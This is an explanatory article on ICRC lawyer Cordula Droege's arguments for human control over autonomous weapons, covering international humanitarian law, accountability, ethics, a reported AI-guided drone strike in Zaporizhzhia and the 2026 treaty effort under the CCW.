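# Cordula Droege on autonomous weapons, AI and the law of war

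## Who Cordula Droege is and the law she works with

Cordula Droege is an international lawyer and a director of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva body that protects victims of war and promotes and helps develop international humanitarian law (IHL). IHL, often called the law of war, limits how the parties to an armed conflict may fight and protects people who are not, or are no longer, fighting. Droege was the ICRC's chief legal officer for at least five years and became one of its public voices on artificial intelligence in war in that post. She has asked governments to preserve human judgement in decisions that put lives at risk and to conclude a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets by themselves once switched on.

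### Career

Droege earned her law degree and doctorate at the University of Heidelberg and a master's in law at the London School of Economics. Early in her career, she worked at the Max Planck Institute for International Law, at the Inter-American Court of Human Rights and for the International Commission of Jurists, a non-governmental organisation. She joined the ICRC in 2005, according to the *Cordula Droege* page on its law and policy blog, and has worked in the field and at headquarters. She headed the lawyers who advise its operations and served as chief of staff to its president before she took over the legal division.

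Biographies still disagree about Droege's title, so the dates of her last two posts take some piecing together. Just Security's author page, *Cordula Droege*, lists her as chief legal officer. Standcom's *Cordula Droege*, from the Standing Commission of the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement, lists her as the ICRC's Director of International Law, Movement and Partnerships. She has held both posts, and the directorship is the current one.

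She was chief legal officer by 12 June 2020, when Atlas Women's profile *Cordula Droege* used that title. The ICRC's biography *Cordula Droege* (2018) gives her the same title and is stored in a web folder for February 2018, which hints that she started earlier, though a folder date is weak evidence.

Droege's directorship almost certainly began in 2026. She was still chief legal officer in late September 2025, when she spoke at the United Nations. The ICRC then advertised her old job in the notice *Head of the Legal Division*, with applications due by 22 March 2026 and a starting date of 1 July. That date fits the four-year terms of the Directorate, the ICRC's executive body, since the ICRC dates the start of the previous team's mandate to 1 July 2022. She therefore most likely moved on 1 July 2026, though this is an inference from the timetable. An ICRC (2026) organisation chart from June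 shows her directorship as one of four under the Director-General. She now oversees the ICRC's work on IHL and disarmament, its policy work, its archives and its cooperation with the rest of the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement.

### The ICRC and the weight of its lawyers' words

The ICRC has 17,000 staff in 90 countries and an annual budget of about 1.8 billion Swiss francs, according to the ICRC's *The Office of the President*. Its standing on legal questions comes more from its mandate than its size. The four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which every state has joined, mention the ICRC by name and give it tasks such as visiting prisoners of war. The statutes of the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement, which governments helped to adopt, also give it the job of spreading knowledge of IHL and preparing the law's development, which includes proposing new rules on weapons.

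The ICRC also produces much of the reference work that government lawyers rely on, including article-by-article commentaries on the Geneva Conventions and a study of customary law, which arises from what states consistently do and accept as binding. Its delegates work in the places where weapons are used. In her Security Council address, published as the ICRC's *We cannot let AI be deployed on the battlefield*, Droege based her authority on 160 years of observing what new weapons did in practice rather than what their makers had promised.

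The ICRC still cannot make law. States write the treaties, and a state can reject the ICRC's reading of them. Because the ICRC depends on persuasion and on the trust of both sides in a war, it has good reason to keep its legal statements consistent. It does this through the head of its legal division, who, according to the vacancy notice for Droege's former post, defines its global legal positions and represents it before governments. A public statement on the law by the person in that post is normally the ICRC's position. For example, Droege delivered the Security Council address in the ICRC's name, and the ICRC published it as its own statement.

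The ICRC's May 2021 call for a treaty on autonomous weapons dates from Droege's time as chief legal officer, but it was issued in the institution's name, so it can't be attributed to her personally. A signed post on the ICRC's blog, which also publishes outside contributors, is less formal than a statement to the Security Council.

### Four rules of war

Three of the rules that matter here are distinction, proportionality and precaution. They govern attacks and bind every state as customary law. Droege named them together in a Bluesky post of 28 February 2026 about the fighting between Iran, Israel and the United States.

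Distinction means that a force may direct its attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. A gunner may shell an ammunition depot but not the block of flats next to it. A related rule protects soldiers who are *hors de combat* (out of the fight) because they have surrendered or are too badly wounded to continue. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. Whether someone is a lawful target can therefore depend on what they are doing, and can change in seconds.

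Proportionality applies to attacks on lawful targets. It forbids an attack if the attacker expects civilian casualties that would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage" they anticipate, in the words of an older ICRC question-and-answer sheet. For example, a commander may have to refrain from attacking a lone sniper if the only bomb available would bring down a crowded building. The rule sets no fixed ratio of casualties to advantage, so the commander has to judge each attack on what they know beforehand.

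Precautions are the steps an attacker has to take to comply with the other two rules. Brehm (2019), in *Targeting people*, a policy note for the British campaign organisation Article 36, summarised the duty as doing everything feasible to verify that the law does not protect the target, and choosing weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. The duty continues after the order to attack, so a pilot who sees a school bus pull up beside the target has to hold fire.

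The fourth rule applies long before any battle. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The organisation that published Brehm's note is named after this article. Before buying a new attack drone, for example, an air force must find out whether crews can direct it at a specific military target and limit its effects. Each state does its own review, and no international body checks the result. The United States, Israel and India are not parties to the Protocol, although the US military reviews its weapons under its own policy.

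All these duties fall on people. In its older sheet, the ICRC was less precise about this. It wrote that autonomous weapons must comply with proportionality, as if the question were whether engineers could program the rule into a machine. In the background paper to its 2021 position, the ICRC (2021) stated that the users of a weapon must meet the requirements of IHL and that the weapon itself cannot. This shifts the question from how clever the machine is to how much its user knows when switching it on. The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon also depends on what the user knows at that moment.

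### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon system as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention after a person has switched it on or launched it. Once activated, the weapon uses sensors to collect signals from its surroundings, such as heat, movement, shape or speed. It strikes when those signals match a stored "target profile", a general description such as the radar signature of a certain kind of military vehicle.

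Such a weapon differs from others because its user, in the words of the 2021 position, "does not choose, or even know, the specific target(s)" or the precise time or place of the strike. The user knows the profile, which describes a type of thing. It becomes clear only when the weapon fires which particular vehicle matches the profile, on which road, and who is nearby. This makes the rules above hard to apply, because proportionality and precautions require a judgement about a particular attack, and the person responsible for that judgement does not know some of the details.

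The background paper sorts weapons by whether a person chooses the specific target, regardless of whether they use artificial intelligence (AI). In its *Frequently asked questions*, published on 11 June 2026, the ICRC pointed out that some autonomous weapons run on simple rule-based software, and that a weapon can use AI for navigation or surveillance without being autonomous. Four cases illustrate this distinction.

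An anti-personnel mine counts as an autonomous weapon. The soldier who lays it knows where it is but not who will step on it, or when. Its sensor is a pressure plate, and its target profile is anything heavy enough to set it off. The ICRC's background paper noted that mines "have also been described as crude" autonomous weapons and listed them as the only anti-personnel ones the ICRC knew to be in use. States regulate them separately, chiefly through the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, and the ICRC (2025) treated them as a special case in its paper on autonomous weapons and IHL. In a blog post, Droege and Maya Brehm call the security that mines offer a "false promise".

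A warship's missile defence is also autonomous. The crew turns it on, its radar detects an object that behaves like an incoming missile, and it fires faster than a sailor could react, without anyone aboard choosing that target. The ICRC is not alarmed by such systems, because they generally work in controlled surroundings against clearly defined military objects. In its 2021 background paper, it found similar limits on most autonomous weapons then in service: short periods in autonomous mode, few or no civilians nearby, and an operator able to step in. This is why the ICRC does not seek to ban all autonomous weapons, a position it restated in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

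A remotely piloted drone falls outside the definition, however sophisticated it is, because its operator watches a video feed, picks out a particular truck and triggers the strike. Under the ICRC's question, the drone still seems to fall outside if the operator locks it onto that truck and jamming then cuts the radio link, provided it stays with the truck the operator picked. But many remote-controlled weapons can already find and track targets unaided, and according to the 2021 paper, a software upgrade or merely a change of doctrine would let them fire unaided as well. Its example is sentry guns at some borders and bases, which select human targets automatically but wait for a person to authorise the shot. If that person approves every suggestion at a glance, the gun stays outside the definition even though the person decides very little. The ICRC addresses part of that problem separately,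 when it discusses software that advises commanders on whom to attack or detain.

A drone becomes an autonomous weapon when no person authorises the shot. Its user sends it to an area with a target profile, such as that of an armoured vehicle, and it attacks whatever matches. By 2021 the ICRC counted loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to hit, among the autonomous weapons in use against radars and possibly vehicles. But in August 2026 Al-Monitor (2026) reported, citing experts, that nobody had yet confirmed the use of a fully autonomous weapon directly against people.

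The drone and the ship's missile defence thus belong to the same legal category, although one may search for targets across a town and the other guards an area of open sea. The definition describes how a weapon applies force. The ICRC's proposed rules address what makes a given weapon more or less dangerous, namely its targets, its surroundings and how long it runs. A March paper by the ICRC (2026) uses nearly the same words for the core of the definition as the 2021 position. States have been working on their own text in the Group of Governmental Experts, where their delegations discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty. In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) called the definition in that draft "workable and principled" and urged states not to narrow it.

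### Her main texts on the subject

- 25 September 2025: address to the UN Security Council in New York, as chief legal officer, on AI in autonomous weapons, in military decision-making and in cyber operations. The debate had opened the day before. The meeting record, the United Nations' *Artificial Intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), lists her as the last speaker of the resumed session.
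- 13 November 2025: a short post on Bluesky about AI in wartime detention, which she described as "no longer a distant prospect".
- 12 June 2026: another short Bluesky post, which stressed that humans remain accountable under IHL when armed forces use AI. It appeared the day after the ICRC published its questions and answers on military AI.
- 15 October 2026: Droege (2026), *AI will not set its own limits in warfare. States must*, a signed post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, a month before the CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November.

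## Her arguments for human control over the use of force

Droege concludes in her October 2026 post that AI will not set its own limits in warfare and that states must do so. The main limit she argues for is human control. She and the ICRC use this term to mean that a person can understand, foresee, limit and stop a weapon's effects, and makes the judgements the law requires. She gave a legal and a historical reason for it in her September 2025 address to the Security Council. The ethical case comes mostly from the ICRC's papers and presidents. On the question of who answers for a death that no person chose, she wrote in a June 2026 Bluesky post that humans remain accountable. Other lawyers disagree about how far that holds in practice.

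### Law: judging an attack in advance

The legal argument has three premises:

1. IHL requires the people who launch an attack to make the judgements about distinction, proportionality and precautions.
2. A person can make those judgements only if they can foresee and limit what the weapon will do.
3. AI makes a weapon's effects harder to foresee.

A person who launches an AI weapon without being able to foresee or limit its effects therefore breaks the law, even if the weapon happens to hit a lawful target.

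In the ICRC's published text of her New York remarks, Droege granted that AI-enabled weapons can find their targets where communications are cut. But she warned that AI raises the risk of users being "unable to understand, predict, and control the weapon's functioning and effects", which would make the weapon indiscriminate and therefore unlawful. An attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not or cannot direct it at a specific military objective, or cannot limit its effects as international humanitarian law requires. Her argument does not rule out AI weapons that their users do control.

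An autonomous weapon's surroundings can make it unpredictable, even if it is as simple as a mine. AI adds a second source of unpredictability, the software. A machine-learning system works out from examples how to recognise a target, and its designers often can't say how it will treat a scene unlike those examples. The international lawyer Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, added that such systems can exploit opportunities their designers never foresaw. In March 2026 the ICRC argued that users can assess a weapon's effects only if strict constraints on both the weapon and its surroundings reduce the number of possible outcomes.

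In a hypothetical case, scouts see enemy fighters cross a valley at dawn, and a commander sends a drone to search it for two hours. The target profile is a person carrying a rifle, and no one can reach the drone by radio after launch. It first finds one of the fighters, whom the commander may lawfully attack. Forty minutes later, a farmer comes out with a rifle to guard his sheep. He matches the profile, but the law protects him as a civilian, because owning a gun does not count as taking part in the fighting. Near the end of the second hour, the drone finds an enemy soldier who has heard it coming and is holding his rifle above his head to surrender. He also matches the profile, but the law protects him because he is surrendering.

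The commander had good grounds to attack the fighters. But nobody made any judgement about the farmer or the surrendering soldier, because neither was there when the drone took off. A pilot watching a video feed could at least have seen the raised rifle and held fire. In remarks published by the ICRC, Peter Maurer, then its president, asked how an attacker will spare injured soldiers "when there is no one there to recognize they are hors de combat". In its March paper, the ICRC describes a similar difficulty with objects that are military only because of how someone uses them, such as a farmhouse that fighters have occupied, since a general profile can't capture the signs of that use.

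Engineers could train the drone to recognise raised arms, which might save this soldier but not one lying unconscious in a ditch. The farmer is a harder case because he differs from the fighter mainly in why he is there, and a human pilot might also mistake him for a fighter.

Wood responded to arguments of this kind in the *Texas National Security Review* in December 2025, writing that distinction limits the use of autonomous weapons but cannot support a blanket ban on them. The valley case partly supports this. If the commander sends the same drone for five minutes over a trench line that civilians left months ago, there is no farmer to hit. A howitzer can kill farmers too, and the law forbids that attack rather than the howitzer. The case of the surrendering soldier doesn't settle the matter either, because a shell may land on a man who raised his hands after it was fired, and the gunner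 who fired it in good faith has committed no crime.

The ICRC answered a similar view in the Group of Governmental Experts, where states had considered a formula based on whether a weapon could be used in compliance with IHL. The ICRC objected that a rule covering only use misses the chance to stop states from developing weapons that are unlawful by design, and gives no guidance on which weapons those are. These are good reasons for clearer rules, but they do not show that the principle of distinction requires a ban.

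The ICRC wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest rather than ban them. Wood's objection does little to weaken the case for the first prohibition, which stays close to what the law already forbids. It weakens the case for the second more, because an army could sometimes use an anti-personnel drone without endangering any civilian. The legal argument best supports limits on where and for how long such a weapon may search, and a complete ban on weapons that target people also needs ethical arguments.

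### Responsibility: who answers for the strike

The law of war depends partly on people expecting to answer for what they do. We usually hold a person responsible for a death if they chose it or should have foreseen it. When a machine picks the target, there may be no such person. If states want someone to answer for each attack, a person has to keep enough control over the weapon to be fairly blamed for what it does.

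A strike on Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, illustrates this argument. On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station there, and one exploded near people running for shelter. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, 19, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48, according to the legal scholar Moffett (2026) in *Faster, not wiser*. The New York Times reporter Kramer gives the first-hand account in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*.

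The evidence for autonomy comes from Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the report by the Russian-language outlet Meduza. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and investigators found Nvidia minicomputers inside them that cost a few hundred dollars each. The minicomputer in the drone that struck the city was unencrypted, so investigators could read the terrain images it used to stay on course and the code showing which targets it was trained to recognise. They concluded that an operator programs the drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station, where it picks out a propane tank or similar object by itself.

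The missing antenna shows only that nobody could intervene after launch. A drone flying blindly to coordinates chosen by a person would not need an antenna either. The claim that this drone selected its own target therefore depends on the Ukrainian experts' reading of the code. The experts showed reporters the wreckage of two other drones, but that of the drone that killed the three civilians does not appear in the article, as Meduza pointed out. The account is detailed and plausible, but it comes from one side in the war.

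The drone was looking for fuel tanks, so this is also compatible with what experts told Al-Monitor that August, that nobody had confirmed the use of a fully autonomous weapon directly against people. A Ukrainian attack near Bakhmut two years before is harder to reconcile with their statement. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wrote that ten drones killed at least two soldiers in that attack, and the drones' maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said that AI had identified the targets. If so, machines had already selected people to kill, but the claim is the manufacturer's own.

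Castellanos-Jankiewicz doubts that anyone will answer for the three deaths in Zaporizhzhia, because the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". He argues that rules based on human control leave a gap when that control is absent. Once jamming cuts a drone off, its operators can be held responsible only for what they did before launch. The Statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, so he thinks prosecutors are unlikely to charge a commander whose weapon kills unforeseeably while no one is watching. He wants enforceable duties for states that field unpredictable weapons, and liability for the companies that build them.

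The gap looks narrower in this case than he suggests. The people who sent the drone chose a petrol station in a city, and Moffett thinks that treating all fuel canisters as targets is likely a war crime. If the station was a civilian object, its attackers can be blamed for aiming at it, whichever tank the software selected. If it was supplying the army, they still had to weigh the harm they could expect to civilians there. The deaths seem to have followed a navigation error. The drone failed to clear a building on its way, which can also happen to a remotely piloted drone, so the strike is weaker evidence about machines choosing the wrong target than it first appears.

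Another, older reply, which Castellanos-Jankiewicz traces to a 2013 paper by the military lawyer Michael Schmitt, is that the person who deploys an autonomous weapon remains responsible for the result. A court can judge a commander's decision to launch a weapon that nobody can watch or recall by what the commander knew at the time. States are responsible for what their armed forces do, whether or not a prosecutor can prove any individual's intent. That leaves the commander who tested the weapon properly, chose a suitable area and still killed someone through a fault that nobody could have foreseen. Criminal law does not punish that commander, just as it does not punish a pilot whose bomb has a faulty fin.

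A treaty could also close some of the gap by requiring human control throughout the attack. Launching a weapon without that control would then breach the treaty, and a lawyer would not need to show that anyone intended a particular death. This is the best reply to Castellanos-Jankiewicz on Droege's behalf, though if the treaty bound only states, national criminal law would still be needed before anyone could be imprisoned.

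His more practical worry is that when a drone flies behind enemy lines with no radio link, nobody can verify what it saw or targeted, even afterwards. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia did recover a good deal of information, but only because the minicomputer was unencrypted, and an army that wanted to avoid blame could easily encrypt it. Holding companies liable would also be difficult. According to Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, Nvidia's minicomputer is not sold in Russia but is available through resale markets, so the chip's maker may never have dealt with whoever built the weapon.

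The political theorist Schwarz (2026), in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, thinks seeking legal compliance is not enough. In her view, humans remain responsible in war, and that responsibility includes asking whether today's choices will lead to a more violent future. On that view, the ministers and engineers who decide to build autonomous weapons are responsible for that decision even before the weapons are used.

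### Ethics: death by calculation

The ethical argument would apply even to a machine that never mistook a civilian for a fighter. It holds that a person who takes another's life owes them some recognition as a human being, and should bear the decision themselves. A machine that matches sensor signals to a profile does neither, so letting it select the people to be killed violates their dignity, including that of soldiers whom the law allows an enemy to kill.

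In her Security Council address, Droege asked states to preserve human judgement in all decisions that put people's lives and dignity at risk, but she didn't develop the point. The ICRC's presidents have gone further. Maurer said that an algorithm should not determine who lives or dies. His successor, Mirjana Spoljaric, asked in 2023 whether we should tolerate a world where "life and death decisions are reduced to machine calculations", in remarks reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *ICRC president calls for new binding international constraints*. L'Osservatorio's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* reports that an ICRC meeting on ethics raised concerns about the loss of human agency and the erosion of moral responsibility, as well as dignity.

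Participants at that meeting also tied the argument to law through the Martens Clause, a passage in the Hague Conventions, early treaties on the conduct of war. Under the clause, people remain protected by the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience in cases no treaty covers. This gives ethical objections a place in legal debate. But lawyers disagree about whether the clause can prohibit a weapon by itself or only guides the interpretation of other rules, and public conscience is hard to measure.

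The obvious difficulty is that attackers in war already kill people without recognising them. A gunner who shells a trench ten kilometres away may never learn how many men were inside. It is hard to see why being killed by a drone that matched your outline to a profile is more degrading than being blown apart by a shell aimed at your trench. If dignity requires the attacker to recognise each victim, it rules out most modern warfare.

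Defenders of the argument can answer that the gunner at least decided to attack that trench at that moment, and has to live with it. This distinguishes the drone from the shell but not from the mine, which also kills whoever sets it off at a time that no person chose. Most states have banned anti-personnel mines, which gives the ethical argument some support, but they did so mainly because mines go on killing and maiming civilians for decades after a war. An appeal to dignity would probably not have been enough to get mines banned if they had only ever killed soldiers.

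A better version of the argument is about mercy. The law permits soldiers to kill certain people but does not require them to kill all of those people. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, the philosopher Michael Walzer collected accounts by soldiers who had an enemy in their sights but couldn't bring themselves to shoot because the man was bathing or holding up his trousers as he ran. An autonomous weapon would not hold back in such cases unless someone programmed it to. Artillery doesn't hold back either, but an army that replaces riflemen with machines loses the restraint those riflemen could show.

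The objection to this is that soldiers also kill out of fear, anger and revenge, and if a machine killed fewer innocent people, more innocent people would die if a human had to make the decision. The ICRC's ethical case will not persuade anyone who judges only by results. People who think it matters in itself how someone comes to be killed may well accept it, but only for weapons aimed at people, since it gives no reason to worry about a ship's defences shooting down a missile.

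### History: the promise of humane weapons

Promoters of military AI answer the arguments above by promising that it will help armies obey the law and spare civilians. Droege told the Security Council that promoters of new weapons had made such promises "for as long as the ICRC can remember". Her examples were chemical weapons, which advocates in the First World War presented as more benign than artillery, and blinding lasers, which in the 1980s were supposed to be less lethal than bullets. She said that the promises had not come true, and that today's most technologically sophisticated wars had brought widespread and indiscriminate devastation. She argued that states should therefore judge AI by evidence and not allow its military use without oversight and regulation.

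The history of chemical weapons supports her argument well. Gas killed a smaller share of the soldiers it injured than shells did, so its advocates had some grounds for calling it more humane. But armies used gas alongside shells rather than instead of them, so it added to the suffering.

Blinding lasers are a poor example of a broken promise, because the promise was never properly tested in war. States banned them in 1995 through a protocol to the CCW, and the ICRC (2026) itself stresses that they did so before use became widespread. The lasers may well have been less lethal than bullets, but states objected to deliberately blinding people for life. The example does support Droege's wish for states to act before a weapon spreads.

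Both examples are also weapons that states later banned, so they make a one-sided sample. The most important omission is guided bombs, which let an air force destroy a single building where Second World War bombers might have flattened the streets around it. Droege acknowledged that ICRC delegates had seen good results from new weapons as well as bad and unconscionable ones, but she gave no example of a good result.

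Her point about today's wars is weaker still as evidence about AI. Terrible destruction in a technologically advanced war shows that the technology didn't prevent it, but not that the technology caused it, since the harm also depends on which targets an army chooses, how many civilian deaths it accepts and how crowded the city is. Establishing the cause would require comparing similar attacks with and without AI, and she cited no such comparison. In its June 2026 questions and answers, the ICRC makes the same broad claim, that these technologies often increase the risks to civilians instead of making battlefields safer.

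The ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *Will AI fundamentally alter how wars are initiated, fought and concluded?* (2024) summarises the opposing case, whose advocates point to human error and mental shortcuts and argue that better technology can make targeting more precise and increase compliance with the law. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long made a version of this argument for autonomous weapons. A robot has no life to protect, he argues, so it can wait until it is sure of a target when a frightened soldier would fire first. The Uruguayan newspaper El País introduced its reprint of the Zaporizhzhia report, *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (2026), by noting that some experts consider AI weapons safer.

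That argument holds only if the machine does better than soldiers in real fighting, with smoke, jamming and an enemy trying to fool it, and the army uses the improvement to spare civilians instead of attacking more often. If a new drone halves the number of civilians killed per strike but the army carries out three times as many strikes, civilian deaths rise by half. Harper (2024), who leads research at the Geneva Academy of International Humanitarian Law and Human Rights, accepted that military AI could reduce harm but feared it would also encourage opportunistic wars and dull people's reactions to violence.

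The history Droege cites is therefore a good reason to make promoters of autonomous weapons prove their claims, though it can't show that those claims will fail. Governments could demand that proof in their weapons reviews, but an army that finds its drones killing the wrong people has little reason to publish the figures.

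## The rules the ICRC wants and the attempt to get a treaty by 2026

From 2015 the ICRC asked states to agree on limits for autonomous weapons, but it left open whether these should be law, policy or shared practice. On 12 May 2021 its president, Peter Maurer, told diplomats in an online briefing that the limits should be legally binding. Droege, as head of the legal division, almost certainly helped prepare this position.

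### The May 2021 position

The ICRC recommended three things:

1. A ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those designed or used in such a way that their effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained".
2. A ban on autonomous weapons "designed or used to apply force against persons".
3. Limits on all other autonomous weapons. These would cover the types of target (for example, only objects that are military by nature), the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations of use (for example, only where there are no civilians). People would also have to supervise the weapon and be able to step in or switch it off in time.

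The ban on unpredictable weapons follows from the legal argument that attackers must be able to foresee and limit an attack's effects. Customary law already prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, so the ban would mostly spell out which autonomous weapons those are. It is aimed at software that its users can't explain, or that keeps learning after launch and changes what it attacks. The ICRC named no weapon then in service that the ban would cover, and it would not cover a warship's missile defence. The word "sufficiently" is vague, since the ICRC did not say how well a commander has to understand a neural network.

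Both ethical and legal arguments support the ban on targeting people. In 2021 it would have required little change from armies, since most states had already given up anti-personnel mines, the only such weapons known to be in use. It would also have stopped owners of sentry guns from letting the guns fire without a person's authorisation. The ban does not cover a drone that hunts tanks, even though the crew will probably die with the tank. This distinction is easy to apply but awkward to defend on grounds of dignity, because a tank's crew have as much dignity as the infantry beside it. The ICRC partly conceded this when it wrote that its ethical concerns apply to any autonomous weapon that endangers people, and are "most acute" when people are the target.

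The ICRC based the limits for other weapons on what armies were already doing. They would allow a missile defence system on the high seas and a loitering munition that searches for military radars. The same munition could not search for pick-up trucks if states adopted the suggested limit on targets, because a pick-up becomes a military objective only through the way someone uses it. In his speech at the launch, *We must decide what role we want human beings to play*, Maurer described a weapon that mistakes civilian buses for troop carriers and strikes every bus over a wide area. A rule about permitted targets would not prevent that, since the weapon's users intended to hit troop carriers. Keeping the weapon away from civilians, or letting it operate for ten minutes instead of ten hours, would do more to prevent such harm.

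### What had changed by August 2026

Five years later the GGE had a draft report containing a set of possible treaty rules. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations and asked states to add two provisions. The rules the ICRC supported were more precise than in 2021, and some were narrower.

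The ICRC backed a draft paragraph on unpredictable weapons that prohibits the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited as required by IHL". The prohibition depends on whether people can control the weapon's effects, rather than on whether they understand the weapon, as in the 2021 wording, and this matters for machine learning. Suppose nobody can explain why a neural network recognises a certain tank, but thousands of realistic tests show that it attacks nothing else in open desert. The 2021 wording would arguably ban that weapon, but the draft paragraph on its own would not. However, a separate paragraph in the draft required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

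The draft left out the ban on targeting people, so the ICRC supplied wording for it. States would prohibit the development and use of weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents a person. The quoted phrase comes almost word for word from the Mine Ban Convention's definition of an anti-personnel mine. It has the advantage of defining these weapons by what triggers them, which an engineer can check, rather than by whom the force is "against".

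The reasons had changed as well. In 2021 the ICRC put ethical considerations first. In the working paper it defended this ban with three other reasons:

- It could hardly imagine realistic fighting in which such weapons would not risk hitting civilians or wounded and surrendering soldiers, or breaking the rule against denying quarter, which forbids fighting so as to leave no survivors.
- Police and border forces might acquire the weapons, although human rights law allows them to use force only as a last resort.
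- Armed groups, criminals and terrorists might get hold of them too.

The ICRC may have judged that government lawyers would find these easier to accept than an appeal to dignity. The point about policing is a useful addition because it still applies if an army can show that its drone would be lawful on an empty battlefield. It also explains why the ICRC wants to ban development as well as use. The CCW covers armed conflict, so a rule on use alone would not apply to the police.

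The ICRC also hardened its position on targets. In 2021 it suggested limiting targets to military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars, as one example of a possible constraint. In 2026 it proposed this limit as a flat rule. Earlier versions of the draft, including one from December 2025, had contained such a rule, but it had since been removed. To explain the rule, the ICRC gave the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians before the weapon strikes.

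The strike in Zaporizhzhia shows why that deletion matters. If the Ukrainian experts read the drone's code correctly, it was looking for fuel tanks, so a ban on targeting people would not have covered it. But a petrol station is not military by nature, so the ICRC's rule would have made it unlawful to send the drone there to pick its own target, even if the station was supplying Ukrainian forces with fuel. The rule would also stop armies from using such weapons against many useful targets, because soldiers in Ukraine drive ordinary cars and shelter in ordinary houses. That may help explain why it was deleted.

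In 2021 the ICRC suggested confining autonomous weapons to places without civilians, but neither of the two proposed additions would do this. The ICRC did insist on keeping the draft's requirement of human judgement and control, with its list of practical measures. In an earlier submission to the UN Secretary-General, it had been willing to let human control guide a treaty without being an explicit requirement.

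### Is new law needed?

In 2021, Maurer said that a treaty should both clarify the existing rules and add to them. This explains how Georgia Hinds, an ICRC legal adviser, could say in Swissinfo's *We have a unique opportunity to regulate autonomous weapons* (2024) that IHL applies to any weapon and that "in that sense there is no regulatory gap", and still call for new binding rules.

The existing rules need clarifying because states interpret them differently. Everyone agrees that an attacker must be able to limit a weapon's effects, but the law does not specify whether a two-hour search by a drone meets that test. A treaty would give armies and manufacturers a common answer. It would also add the ban on targeting people and the limit on types of target, both of which would prohibit some attacks that are lawful today.

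Several states oppose a treaty. Russia has told the GGE for years that existing IHL is sufficient, and Israel takes a similar view. India has called a treaty premature. In December 2021 the United States proposed a non-binding code of conduct instead. These states have serious arguments. The law already forbids indiscriminate attacks by any means, and states must review new weapons before using them. A treaty might adopt a definition that technology soon makes obsolete, or ban a weapon more accurate than the artillery it would replace. It also might not restrain governments that already ignore the existing rules.

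The history of landmines is the best answer to them. The principle of distinction applied to mines long before 1997, and armies still laid them where farmers and children would step on them. Only a specific ban persuaded many governments to destroy their stocks. Clear prohibitions are also easier to enforce than standards that depend on what a commander expected. In the Zaporizhzhia case, a lawyer relying on existing law has to establish what the petrol station was being used for and what harm the attackers foresaw. Under the ICRC's rule on targets, the lawyer would only have to show that the drone itself selected the tank.

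This is a much stronger argument for adding rules than for restating them. A treaty that only repeated IHL would still help weapons reviewers, but the sceptics would be largely right that it changed little on the battlefield. The two provisions the ICRC wanted to add in August 2026 would have changed the most, and the ICRC warned that the text should not "merely restate" IHL.

### Who has spoken for the ICRC

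There seems to be no published statement by Droege to the GGE or any other CCW meeting. The ICRC's president repeated the three recommendations in a recorded message to the CCW's previous review conference in December 2021 (Maurer, 2021, *Autonomous weapon systems raise ethical concerns for society*). The ICRC issued its March 2024 statement to the GGE, *Future generations must be protected* (ICRC, 2024), in its own name. When the working paper came out in August 2026, Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's arms unit, explained to reporters which weapons the ICRC wanted to ban. Larson (2026), in *World must rein in autonomous weapons*, quoted him calling them "the most unacceptable".

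Droege defended the position elsewhere. According to the International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement's *Towards a Movement position on autonomous weapon systems* (2022), she was a panellist at a workshop on 3 February 2022 where the Movement was working out its common position. Maya Brehm, by then an ICRC legal adviser, co-chaired the workshop. Droege's Security Council address in 2025 and her blog post of October 2026 reached wider audiences. She probably influenced the CCW talks mostly indirectly, through the legal positions that her division drafted and others read out.

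### From the 2023 appeal to the Geneva conference

On 5 October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric jointly appealed to states to negotiate a treaty with clear prohibitions and restrictions by 2026. The GGE spent the roughly three years before that deadline on a more modest task. Its mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Article 36's *No reason to delay negotiations*, 2024), so delegations could draft rules without agreeing to make them legally binding.

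Support outside the GGE was broad. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, for a resolution that urged the GGE to complete its elements with a view to future negotiations. Russia and the United States voted against it. The vote overstates support for a treaty, because a state could vote for the resolution without promising to join one. A better measure is the count in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, which the campaign published halfway through the November 2026 conference.

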